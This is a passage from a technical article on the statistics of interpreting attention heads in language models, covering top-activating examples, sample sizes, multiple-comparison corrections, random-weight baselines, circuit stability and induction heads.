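|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

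Annotators found far fewer patterns in random sentences than in the top-activating ones, so the top-activating sentences did have something in common. But the annotators found patterns just as often for random directions as for neurons, and there is no reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept. A shared theme among a unit's top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the unit represents that theme.

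Bolukbasi and colleagues also report an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the datasets. This average may come from only a few neurons. They write that they annotated 25 neurons, but the four datasets together also have 25 sets of sentences, which would leave only one dataset per neuron. The 25 may instead be neuron-dataset pairs.

They suggest three causes. The first is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so the most extreme sentences in any direction come from a different region in each dataset. A simple classifier could identify with high accuracy which of the four datasets a sentence came from, using only its vector. The second is that sentences about similar things have similar vectors, so the sentences at the edge of a region are often neighbours that share a topic. The third is that people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One annotator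 reported an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another reported 1.6.

A few unusual sentences also recur. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others account for 48% of all top activations, and a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top sentences for 56 neurons. These outliers can't fully explain the illusion, because it persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1% or even 10% of sentences.

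Some directions do have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested pairs of a neuron and a common token. In about 1.6% of these pairs, the token became steadily more frequent or steadily less frequent in all four datasets as the neuron's activation increased, which is far more than expected by chance. They therefore recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets rather than giving up on interpreting neurons.

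The reasoning carries over to attention because the selection step is similar. For a fixed query, a head ranks tokens by the dot product of their keys with that query, which orders them along a direction in the space of keys. The tokens with the highest scores are the extremes of whatever text the researcher supplied, and they may share a topic only because they are neighbours in that space. The BERT experiment doesn't show how often this happens with heads. A head's score depends on two tokens, so an accidental pattern would have to fit both, and softmax compares each token only with others in the same text.

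### Three heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to examine attention heads that researchers had first studied on narrow tasks. One is an early-layer head that helps Claude Haiku 3.5 track line width. It attends from each line break to the previous one, which lets the model work out how many characters the line contains.

On broader text, the same head also attended from the second part of a year to the first. Claude's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776". The head also attended between the parts of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours accounted for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues looked at. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each behaviour, so the three are less likely to be versions of a single operation.

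The researchers could have seen the first behaviour thousands of times in texts with fixed line widths without discovering the other two. More inputs of the same kind would have made them more confident that the head handles line breaks, but would not have shown them what else it does.

Even on broader text, the attention maps did not show the limits of the year behaviour. Both the examples and QK attributions, which break a score down into pairs of features, suggested that it covered every year from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues then changed the year in a fixed prompt and found that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Top-activating examples are poorly suited to finding such a limit because they leave out years that the head ignores. To find failures, a researcher has to choose inputs by their content, not by how the head responds. The exact cutoff may depend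 on the prompt, since Luger and colleagues tested only one.

The second head is an answer selection head, which earlier work had studied on multiple-choice questions. It attends to the correct answer, and its OV circuit copies the answer's label to the output. But none of its top-activating examples in HeadVis were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues find this unsurprising because such questions are rare in the full dataset and a model is unlikely to devote a whole head to them. They think the head more generally finds content that the model has marked as relevant and helps to repeat it. They show it doing this in multiple-choice questions, a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers.

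This head is harder to classify than the line width head. Its queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud with no clusters, yet entirely different features are active in the different kinds of text. One could describe it as having a single general role or several roles that follow the same template. Luger and colleagues lean towards a single role but say they are not fully convinced, because their analysis covers "only a handful of examples" and they have not surveyed the head systematically. They also lack a description precise enough to test. They could check a definite rule against every example in the dataset and count the exceptions, but "relevant content" is so broad that it is hard to say what would be an exception.

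The third head, from the middle layers, mostly attends between places, people and teams. In one text it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. This suggested that the head tends not to link things that belong together. In sentences the researchers wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

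They then generated 185 sentences that listed five cities and claimed that all of them were in one country, when one was actually foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. If the head treated the five cities alike, the foreign one would come first only about 20% of the time. The head's queries and keys also fit this explanation. The average cosine similarity between a country's query and the keys of its own cities was −0.47, while for cities elsewhere it was close to zero. (Cosine similarity runs from −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions to 1 for vectors that point the same way.)

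The rule was much less clear on natural text. Some of the head's examples were not about places, and in others it attended between places in the same region with no odd one out. The "Ivory" example made sense only after the researchers traced information about Zambia to an unrelated word. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have found part of what the head does with places. The 98% is convincing for the false sentences it came from, which all follow one template, but it does not estimate how often the head follows the rule in ordinary writing.

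### Checking heads on broad text

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined one head, L10H7 in GPT-2 small, much more thoroughly. It had puzzled earlier researchers because it seemed to work against the right answer. They had used unfinished sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and Mary hands some milk to someone, so the next word should be "John". Other heads copy "John" to the output, but L10H7 makes that word less likely.

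The head's behaviour makes more sense on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has just appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its probability, which raises the probability of "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. It always looks harmful in the sentences about John and Mary, because the right answer there is always a name that has already appeared, but the head improves the model's predictions on the training distribution as a whole.

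To test this explanation, they replaced the output of head L10H7 with its average and found the predictions this affected most in OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. The top 5% of predictions accounted for half of the head's benefit. In 80% of the sampled cases from this group, the model was about to repeat an earlier token, and L10H7 attended to that token and lowered its probability.

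That result covers only the strongest cases, so they also ran a test on all of their OpenWebText data. They removed everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, they kept only the contributions from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model considered most likely to come next, and only the part of each contribution that made the same token less likely. They then compared the model's predictions with its original ones:

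$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{whole effect removed}}}$$

Here $\overline{D}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions, which is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the predictions overall, and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where removing the head's effect changed the predictions most. Testing the explanation only on these cases would therefore have made it look more complete than it is.

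McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly when or how strongly the head suppresses a token. Still, an average over broad text is much better evidence for a claim about the head's main role than any number of sentences about John and Mary.

Such a detailed study is hard to repeat for every head. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) surveyed all 144 heads in GPT-2 small in less depth. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined head outputs of each layer to find that layer's features. Each feature's direction has one section per head, and a section's relative length roughly indicates how much that head contributes to the feature. For each head, they inspected the ten features to which it contributed most by this measure.

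They estimate that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated roles. If so, a head that appears to do one thing on a narrow dataset probably does other things elsewhere, and the line width head is typical in this respect.

The estimate is rough and could be wrong in either direction. A head may have more roles than its ten features suggest, because its other roles may rank lower. It may also have fewer. The answer selection head, for example, would look polysemantic if someone listed its features for multiple-choice questions, sentiment and dialogue, although Luger and colleagues think it probably has a single role. Bolukbasi and colleagues' concern also applies here, because Kissane and colleagues interpreted the features partly from top-activating examples, but they reduced the risk by including examples from randomly chosen ranges of activation.

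They also checked one feature for failures. The feature responds to a token when "board" followed the same token earlier in the text, as in a passage that repeats "blackboard". They wrote a simple rule to detect this and applied it to a million tokens. In 68 cases the rule applied but the feature was inactive, and in all of them "board" clearly should not come next. The feature's strong responses matched the rule closely, but some weak ones did not. Researchers could test a head in the same way if they can state what it does as a rule.

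### Displays built for many inputs

Yeh and colleagues designed AttentionViz around queries and keys instead of weights so that it could show many texts at once. It draws a head's queries and keys as points in a single picture. A query and a key that lie close together should have a high score.

Distances between queries and keys do not normally match attention scores closely, so Yeh and colleagues adjust the vectors. They shift all the keys by the same vector, which leaves the attention weights unchanged. They also multiply the queries by a constant and divide the keys by it, which leaves the scores unchanged. On one dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and dot product was −0.938 in BERT and −0.792 in GPT-2. These correlations are for the vectors before the tool reduces them from 64 dimensions to two or three, which can distort distances. One of the experts they interviewed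 asked how far she could trust the shapes she saw.

For language models, each picture includes 200 randomly chosen sentences from a dataset, or about 10,000 points per head. The shapes were highly consistent across datasets, except that in some later layers of BERT, queries and keys formed layered bands only for a dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. These heads attended mostly to the start, middle and end of the text, perhaps because the two sentences meet in the middle. Someone who used only that dataset could have mistaken this pattern for the heads' general behaviour.

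The image samples are much smaller. AttentionViz shows ten images for one vision transformer and four for another. The four images give 1,576 points per head, counting queries and keys separately. Patches from the same image resemble one another in colour, subject and lighting, so they vary much less than the same number of patches from different images would.

Even a larger random sample of text would consist mostly of common words, and Yeh and colleagues suggest trying other sampling methods to reduce this bias. HeadVis addresses a related problem. It sorts texts into ten groups by their largest attention weight and samples from every group, so a user can also see what a head does when it responds moderately or weakly. Because the groups are sampled equally, the examples don't show how common each behaviour is.

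HeadVis displays are now available for far more models. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced displays for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on the website Neuronpedia. All the displays draw their examples from the same text collection, pile-uncopyrighted. This makes heads easier to compare, but users can't check an interpretation against a second dataset without computing new examples. Some of the models, such as Gemma-3-27B-IT, were trained to follow instructions, so the collection may not represent the conversations people have with them.

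### Why researchers still choose inputs by hand

Constructed inputs are sometimes a better place to start than random text. Many things vary at once in natural text, so it can be hard to tell what a head is responding to, whereas in a constructed input a researcher can change one thing and keep the rest fixed. The sweep over years revealed a limit that natural examples had not, and the sentences about cities revealed a mechanism that was barely visible in the head's attention on real text.

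The same approach works for images. Yeh and colleagues gave a vision transformer artificial colour and brightness gradients and found one head that grouped patches by hue and another that grouped them by brightness, wherever the patches were in the image. In photographs, patches of similar colour often belong to the same object, so it is hard to separate colour from subject matter. Gradients avoid this problem because they contain little besides colour and brightness. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how much the two heads rely on colour and brightness in ordinary photographs.

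Olah and Jermyn defend this kind of exploration more generally in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, arguing that young sciences often begin with qualitative discoveries and become more quantitative as they mature. For example, biologists discovered cells long before doctors could count white blood cells in cancer research. This is a good reason to publish a striking attention map early, but it does not make the map evidence about a population.

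A researcher who has found a hypothesis in a few chosen inputs can test it on others. Luger and colleagues tested theirs about the place head by moving from a few sentences about footballers and countries to 185 new ones about cities, and then returning to natural text. McDougall and colleagues went further and measured how much of their head's effect copy suppression explains across broad text. The original sentences can still illustrate the hypothesis, but they can't count as a test of it, because the researcher used them to form it.

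## How many inputs a claim needs

Suppose a researcher draws one head's attention map for five random sentences that contain a pronoun. In all five, the pronoun attends most strongly to the noun it stands for. Even a head that fails on 40% of such sentences would get all five right about 8% of the time.

If a head fails on a share $p$ of all sentences, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ random ones is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, researchers rule out a failure rate only if it would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out, known as the upper limit at 95% confidence, is therefore

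$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Random inputs, all showing the pattern | Exception rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For about 20 or more inputs, dividing 3 by the number of inputs gives nearly the same answer. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the population, so 59 random sentences are as informative about a billion sentences as about a million.

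The number of inputs needed depends on the claim. Seeing an attention head follow a pattern on five out of five inputs is just enough to show that it does so more often than not. Showing that it almost always does so takes dozens or hundreds of inputs. In both cases, the researcher must have drawn the inputs at random and decided beforehand what counts as a success. If she picked inputs because they showed the pattern, adding more of them doesn't strengthen either claim.

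### Patterns with exceptions

When a few inputs break the pattern, the true rate could be higher or lower than the observed one. Luger and colleagues' test of the head that singles out foreign cities is an example, with a success rate of 98% in 185 sentences. This means 181 or 182 successes. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that are compatible with an observed rate $\hat p$:

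$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for 95\% confidence.}$$

For 181 successes out of 185, the range is roughly 95% to 99%. For 9 out of 10, it would be 60% to 98%.

The interval assumes that every sentence is a separate test of the head. But 185 sentences with five cities each contain 925 city mentions, so the same cities and countries probably appear many times. If the head handles France correctly in one sentence, it will probably do so in the next, and the second success adds little evidence. If the sentences covered only 37 countries, five times each, and the head always treated a country the same way, there would be only 37 independent observations. The same success rate would then give an interval from about 87% to nearly 100%. The head would still do far better than the 20% expected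 by chance, so the repetition weakens the estimate of the rate much more than the conclusion that the pattern is real.

### Tokens from the same text

The same problem is more serious when researchers count tokens. A head produces a row of weights for every token, so ten texts of 100 tokens give 1,000 rows. But the tokens in one text share a topic, a style and many words, and they all attend over the same keys. If the head behaves unusually at one token, it is more likely to do so at others in the same text.

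Statisticians describe this with a within-text correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if two tokens from the same text are no more alike than tokens from different texts, and 1 if all tokens in a text behave identically. With $n$ tokens in total and $m$ in each text, the number of independent tokens that would be equally informative is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 tokens give as much information as about 92 independent ones (1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1)). If the head shows a pattern at 80% of these tokens, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Treating the tokens as independent would give a margin of 2.5 points.

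Using more texts helps a great deal, while using longer ones barely helps. At this correlation, ten texts of 1,000 tokens are equivalent to about 99 independent tokens, and ten texts of any length can never be equivalent to more than 100. Taking ten tokens from each of 100 texts still gives 1,000 tokens, but they are now equivalent to about 526 independent ones. Image patches have the same problem. At the same correlation, the 788 queries that AttentionViz shows for four images would be equivalent to about 38 independent ones.

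The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration. Researchers can estimate the real value from their own data, provided they have several texts.

Vig and Belinkov's sample largely avoids this. They extracted 10,000 Wikipedia articles, sampled 100,000 sentences from them and measured 10,000 of those, an average of one sentence per article. The sentences averaged 27.7 tokens, or about 277,000 in total. At a correlation of 0.1 within sentences, these would be equivalent to about 75,000 independent tokens, which is plenty for an average over the corpus. But the sentences all come from an encyclopedia, and Vig and Belinkov say that song lyrics or dialogue might give different patterns.

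### Searching through many heads

Choosing a head after looking at the maps creates a separate problem. Suppose that any head fits a given sentence by chance 30% of the time. One particular head would then fit five sentences in a row with probability 0.3⁵, about 1 in 400. This would be good evidence if the researcher had looked at only that head. In GPT-2 small, however, she has 144 heads to choose from. If they are independent, the probability that at least one of them fits all five sentences is

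$$1 - (1 - 0.3^5)^{144} \approx 0.30.$$

In the largest StarCoder2 model, with 1,920 heads, the probability is 99%. A reader who sees only the figure, with one head and five matching sentences, can't tell whether the researcher examined one head or all of them.

Heads in a trained model often resemble one another, so they are not independent. This can change the 30% somewhat, but the probability can't exceed 144 × 0.3⁵, or 35%, however the heads are related. The Bonferroni correction uses this bound and divides the 5% threshold by the number of heads, which gives 0.00035 for GPT-2 small. She would need seven matching sentences to meet this threshold, or nine if the model had 1,920 heads. A few more random sentences are therefore enough to make up for a very large search, as long as the chance rate of 30% per sentence is right.

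The correction has to cover everything the researcher would have accepted as a finding. If she would also have published a head that linked verbs to objects or adjectives to nouns, those comparisons count too. Choosing the head with one set of sentences and testing it on new ones is often simpler. Only one head is then being tested, so the probability of five new matches by chance is again 1 in 400.

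*The heads hypothesis* (Pande, Budhraja and colleagues, 2021) tested all of BERT's heads for four roles. For each role, it defined which tokens a head should attend to. A "local" head, for instance, should attend to tokens at most two positions away. A head's score for a role is its average weight on the role's tokens divided by its average weight on all tokens, so a head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1. In the three-token example, the score for a role that requires attention to the second token would be 0.4 divided by 1/3, or 1.2.

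They computed one score per text for 1,000 texts from each of four tasks, which avoids treating tokens as independent. They assigned a role to a head only if a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that its mean score was 3 or less. This made about 2,300 tests, each at the 5% level. A correction would have changed little, because only 1.8% of the p-values were between 0.05 and 0.95. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the hypothesis under test is true.)

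Pande and colleagues argue that testing is necessary because a few extreme texts can inflate an average, and they show a head whose average is above 3 but fails the test. The test protects against sampling error, but not against a skewed distribution. If a head scores 1 on 80% of texts and 16 on the rest, its mean is 4, and with 1,000 texts it would easily pass, even though it shows no preference in most texts. To support a claim about what a head usually does, a study needs to count the texts in which the head does it.

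### Fixed rules and shuffled inputs

The calculation above assumed a chance rate of 30%, but a researcher has to find out the actual rate. Pande and colleagues found that, on average, 71% of the heads with a syntactic role also had a local role, because grammatically linked words are often neighbours.

In Vig and Belinkov's corpus, the probability of such a direct link falls from 42% for adjacent tokens to 7% for tokens five positions apart and 2% at ten positions. Their baseline was the share of all token pairs with a link, whatever the distance. In a 28-word sentence, about 27 of the 378 possible pairs are linked, or 7%. Their previous-token head only matches the 42% for adjacent tokens, but it appears to specialize in grammar when compared with this baseline.

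In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) used a stricter comparison. They treated each of BERT's 144 heads as a simple classifier that, for each word in annotated *Wall Street Journal* text, chose the other word that received the most attention. They compared the best head for each grammatical relation with the best fixed-offset rule, such as "always choose the next word".

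| Relation | Best head | Best fixed-offset rule |
|---|---|---|
| Direct object of a verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Determiner of a noun ("the") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Object of a preposition | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Passive auxiliary ("was" in "was sold") | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Verb particle ("up" in "gave up") | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

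The verb-particle head has the highest accuracy, but a rule that always chooses the previous word gets 91.4%. For nouns that modify nouns, the best head's accuracy is 70.4%, only 0.2 points above the baseline (last column). That advantage is meaningless because Clark and colleagues could choose from 144 heads in two directions.

One head in layer 4 performs best on both noun modifiers and passive auxiliaries. Its results for noun modifiers are consistent with a head that only attends to the next word. For passive auxiliaries, the next word is right only 40.5% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the head, so the head must be doing more than that. A researcher who compared the head with a fixed rule on only one of these relations could have reached either conclusion, depending on which one they tested.

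Clark and colleagues also used a different annotated dataset to test whether heads link different mentions of the same person or thing. The best head chose a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest mention was right 27% of the time, and choosing the nearest one with the same main word was right 52% of the time, so the head does more than match words. It was less accurate than a fairly simple program of four hand-written rules, which reached 69%.

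Other patterns are naturally compared with an even spread of attention. In a sample of 1,000 random Wikipedia passages, Clark and colleagues found that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator token. The separator usually appears twice in a passage of 128 tokens, so an even spread would give it about 1/64 of the attention. Sampling error could not plausibly explain such a large difference.

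Shuffling gives a baseline when no obvious rule is available. If a researcher shuffles the words of each text and a diagonal attention pattern remains, the head is responding to position. Attention sinks would also remain, since they form even on random tokens. However, shuffled text is unlike anything in the training data, so a pattern that disappears may have depended on grammar or on the input being normal text. Shuffling the annotations instead of the words avoids this problem, for example by pairing each verb with a random noun from the same sentence. If the head does equally well on the false pairs, it isn't detecting the verbs' objects.

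### Untrained models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran the standard analyses of the time. They found brain signals that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to neural networks. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method finds a mechanism there, the same finding in a trained network is weak evidence.

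The researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights and averaged the vectors in each layer. They then looked for directions that correlated with whether the review was positive, and some correlations had p-values below 0.05. They deliberately did not correct for the number of comparisons and expect that doing so would remove these results.

A second experiment gave results that a correction can't remove. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict sentiment from each layer's vectors, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still passes on enough information about which words are in a sentence for a probe to beat guessing. The lack of a significant difference doesn't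 prove that trained BERT adds nothing, and its advantage did grow in the later layers. In a similar test on parts of speech, only the middle layers of trained BERT were significantly better than the random copies.

The test itself is simple. If $k$ of $B$ random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

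This test can also account for a search through many heads. The researcher repeats the whole search in each random network and compares the trained model's best head with the best head from each random network. Every network then has the same 144 chances to produce an accidental match, so no further correction is needed.

Random weights are often too easy a comparison for attention maps. As Pande and colleagues note, an untrained head spreads its attention roughly evenly, so almost any clear pattern will stand out against it. Clark and colleagues' last experiment shows the difference a harder comparison makes. They trained a classifier to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically.

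| Information available to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always choose the word to the right) | 26% |
| Word vectors and maps from a BERT with mostly random weights | 30% |
| Word vectors and distances, no attention | 58% |
| Attention maps from trained BERT | 61% |
| Word vectors and attention maps from trained BERT | 77% |

The maps from trained BERT appear to add 47 points compared with the random model, but only 19 compared with the classifier given the words and their distances. The 19 points are still good evidence that the maps contain information about grammar. Without word vectors, the maps scored only 3 points higher than that classifier.

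In models with a causal mask, even an untrained head can produce a heatmap that seems to show a meaningful pattern. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can see. In a text of 20 tokens, the first token receives weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/20, an average of 0.18. The last token receives attention only from itself, for an average of 0.0025. The heatmap is darkest in its first column, and someone who averaged the columns might report an attention sink, although the pattern comes entirely from the mask. They could catch the mistake by comparing the heatmap with one from an untrained copy of the model.

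*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other controls that randomise less, such as resetting only one block of layers, rotating the vectors in a layer at random or using a partly trained version of the model. Each tests a different explanation of the result. Resetting one block, for instance, can show whether a pattern depends on what that block learned or was already present in the vectors it received.

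### How results change with the sample

Confidence intervals work well for a single rate. For more complicated findings, such as a list of the heads that matter for a task, researchers can check stability by repeating the analysis on other inputs. In one experiment, Dangal and Shakya corrected for about 63 tests, but some estimates still varied up to twofold between runs with identical settings.

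*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) studies this problem for circuit discovery. A circuit is a small part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. It consists of components, such as attention heads, and the connections between them, called edges. To find a circuit, researchers score each edge's importance on many inputs and keep the edges with the highest average scores.

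The scores come from activation patching, in which researchers run the model on a prompt, replace what one edge carries with what it would carry on an altered prompt, and measure how much the output changes. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so exact scores take a lot of compute, and Méloux and colleagues computed them only for this model on two tasks. The model has to name the right person in sentences like those about John and Mary in one task, and complete a date with a later year than the one in the prompt in the other.

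The standard deviation of an edge's exact score across inputs was often close to half its mean. If an edge's average effect is 1, its effect on a single input could easily be 0.5 or 1.5. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, so estimating the average effect to within 10% takes about (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.1)², or 96, independent inputs. A faster method that approximates the scores from gradients often had standard deviations larger than the mean, so it would need about four times as many inputs.

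Méloux and colleagues then measured how this affects the finished circuits, using the bootstrap. They created 100 new datasets by drawing inputs at random from the original one, with replacement, so that some inputs appeared several times and others not at all. They ran the gradient-based version of circuit discovery on each dataset and compared the edges of the resulting circuits $E_1$ and $E_2$ using the Jaccard index:

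$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

This is the number of edges that appear in both circuits divided by the number that appear in at least one. It is 1 if the circuits are identical and 0 if they share no edges. For example, if two circuits have ten edges each and share seven, together they contain 13 different edges, and the index is 7/13, or about 0.54.

| Average Jaccard index between bootstrap circuits | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
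|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the right person | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Making a verb agree with its subject | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Completing a date with a later year | not listed | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The average is 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that index share 72% of their edges. Even so, a slightly different sample would probably produce a noticeably different circuit. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest describing a circuit as stable only if its average index is above 0.8, and just one of the eight results in the table meets that threshold.

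New datasets of the same kind gave more stable circuits, with an average index of 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. Surprisingly, resampling the same inputs changed circuits more than replacing them did. The circuits also differed sharply in quality. For Llama-3.2-1B on the task of naming the right person, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs, against 15% for circuits from new datasets. Resampling alone seems unlikely to cause such a gap, so the experiments may have differed in some other way, such as dataset size. Most researchers also wouldn't publish a circuit that disagrees with the full model on two thirds of inputs, so its instability is less of a concern.

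Changes to the method had even larger effects. On the date task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of the method produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges with only three in common. The versions differed in how they combined the scores and what they used as a replacement when patching. But the two circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs, so good performance did not determine a unique explanation, just as a head's output may not determine its attention weights. Méloux and colleagues note that instability alone doesn't prove that several explanations are equally good, since part of it may come from small samples or approximation error.

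Some parts of the circuits were much more stable than the whole. The connection from one attention head in layer 9 to the output appeared in 84% of 330 circuits found for the date task in GPT-2 small under many different settings. The Jaccard index counts a marginal edge as much as a crucial one, so it can be low even when the crucial edges are stable. The evidence is also limited to three simple language tasks and one family of methods.

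None of these experiments measured attention weights, so they don't show that attention maps are unstable. A heatmap shows the exact weights the model computed, but those weights may vary more or less across inputs than causal effects do. The results are more relevant to claims that a head matters for a task. Even if a researcher supports her map with a patching experiment on the same sentence, the head's effect on another sentence may be half or twice as large.

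Resampling is also useful when a study ranks heads by how much attention they give to a certain kind of token and displays the top ten. The researcher can draw bootstrap samples of her texts, rank the heads again for each sample and report how often each head stays in the top ten. She should resample whole texts, since resampling tokens would treat tokens from the same text as independent. This takes little computation because she can reuse the attention weights. But it can't correct for a badly chosen dataset, because every bootstrap sample contains only texts from that dataset.

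### Claims that need only one example

Some claims don't need a sample. If someone claims that a head always attends to the previous token, one map in which it doesn't is enough to refute the claim. One map is also enough to prove that a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a certain word on at least one input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands, because such work is meant to generate hypotheses.

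But many claims that sound like existence claims are also general claims. "BERT has a head that finds the direct objects of verbs" means that there is a head that does this for most verbs. If heads fit a single sentence by chance 30% of the time, about 43 of BERT's 144 heads would fit any one example, so finding one that fits is little evidence for the claim. Clark and colleagues make such a claim and support it with an accuracy of 86.8% over an annotated corpus.

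Claims about what a head can do have a similar problem. Suppose one map shows a pronoun attending to an earlier mention of the right person, and a researcher concludes the head can identify what pronouns refer to. The head may have followed a cruder rule that happened to give the right answer. In Clark and colleagues' data, choosing the nearest earlier mention with the same main word, such as another "she", is right for 47% of pronouns. A head that only matches repeated words would therefore link a single pronoun correctly nearly half the time, so one correct link is little evidence against this rule. Such a head would get five random pronouns in a row right only about 2% of the time, so even a small random sample can provide much stronger evidence.

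## Induction heads: a visual pattern that gained mathematical and experimental support

Some patterns in attention maps have passed much harder tests than appearing in a few sentences. The best-known example is the induction head, an attention head that helps a language model repeat sequences from earlier in a text. If "Dursley" followed "Mr" earlier, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mr".

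Elhage and colleagues described these heads in a model with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. They showed the pattern on the opening of *Harry Potter*, though they warned against relying on this single text, and then on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Random tokens have no grammar or common word pairings that a head could use to pick out the right token.

Suppose a text consists of 25 random tokens followed by the same 25 tokens again. From each token in the second copy, an induction head attends to the token that followed its first occurrence, which is 24 positions back. This produces a diagonal stripe in the heatmap, 24 cells from the main diagonal. With a block of 50 tokens, the stripe would be 49 cells away, so the head can't be attending to a fixed distance. In the first copy, where the tokens have no earlier occurrence, the head attends to the marker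 at the start of the text, which serves as an attention sink.

### How two heads produce the stripe

In the sequence "green lamp seven green", preceded by a start marker, an induction head at the second "green" should attend to "lamp". A head in the first layer can't do this, because its score for "lamp" depends only on the tokens "green" and "lamp". The vector at "lamp" doesn't indicate that "green" came before it.

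A previous-token head in the first layer supplies this information. It attends from each token to the one before, and its OV circuit writes information about that earlier token into the residual stream. The vector at "lamp" then also encodes that the preceding token was "green".

The induction head, in the second layer, computes its keys from this added information. Its query at the last token represents "green", and so does its key at "lamp", so "lamp" gets a high score. If a match scores 6 and everything else scores 0, the weights are as follows:

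| | Start marker | green | lamp | seven | green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the key represents | nothing | start marker | green | lamp | seven |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.990 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The induction head's OV circuit then copies "lamp" to the output. Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the second head uses the first head's output to compute its keys.

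In a text of 500 tokens with one match, the same score of 6 would give a weight of 0.45, because softmax divides the attention among many more tokens. A paler stripe in a longer text therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the head matches tokens less well.

The stripe also doesn't show which mechanism produced it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2. An earlier head attends from the second "green" to the first and copies the first one's position. The induction head then moves that position forward by one and attends to the token there. The attention map would look the same, but the information about the match would enter through the query instead of the key.

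### Checking the weights

The first mechanism makes predictions about the model's weights, which a researcher can check without choosing any inputs. If the previous-token head works perfectly, the part of the induction head's score that comes from K-composition is

$$s_{ij} = t_i^{\top} W\, t_{j-1},$$

where $t_i$ stands for the token at position $i$. The matrix $W$ combines the weights along the path from the tokens through the previous-token head to the induction head's QK circuit. It has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. For the head to match identical tokens, the entries on the diagonal, where a token meets itself, should tend to be large.

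A second matrix, for the OV circuit, lists how much attending to each token raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. If the head copies, the diagonal entries of this matrix should also tend to be large.

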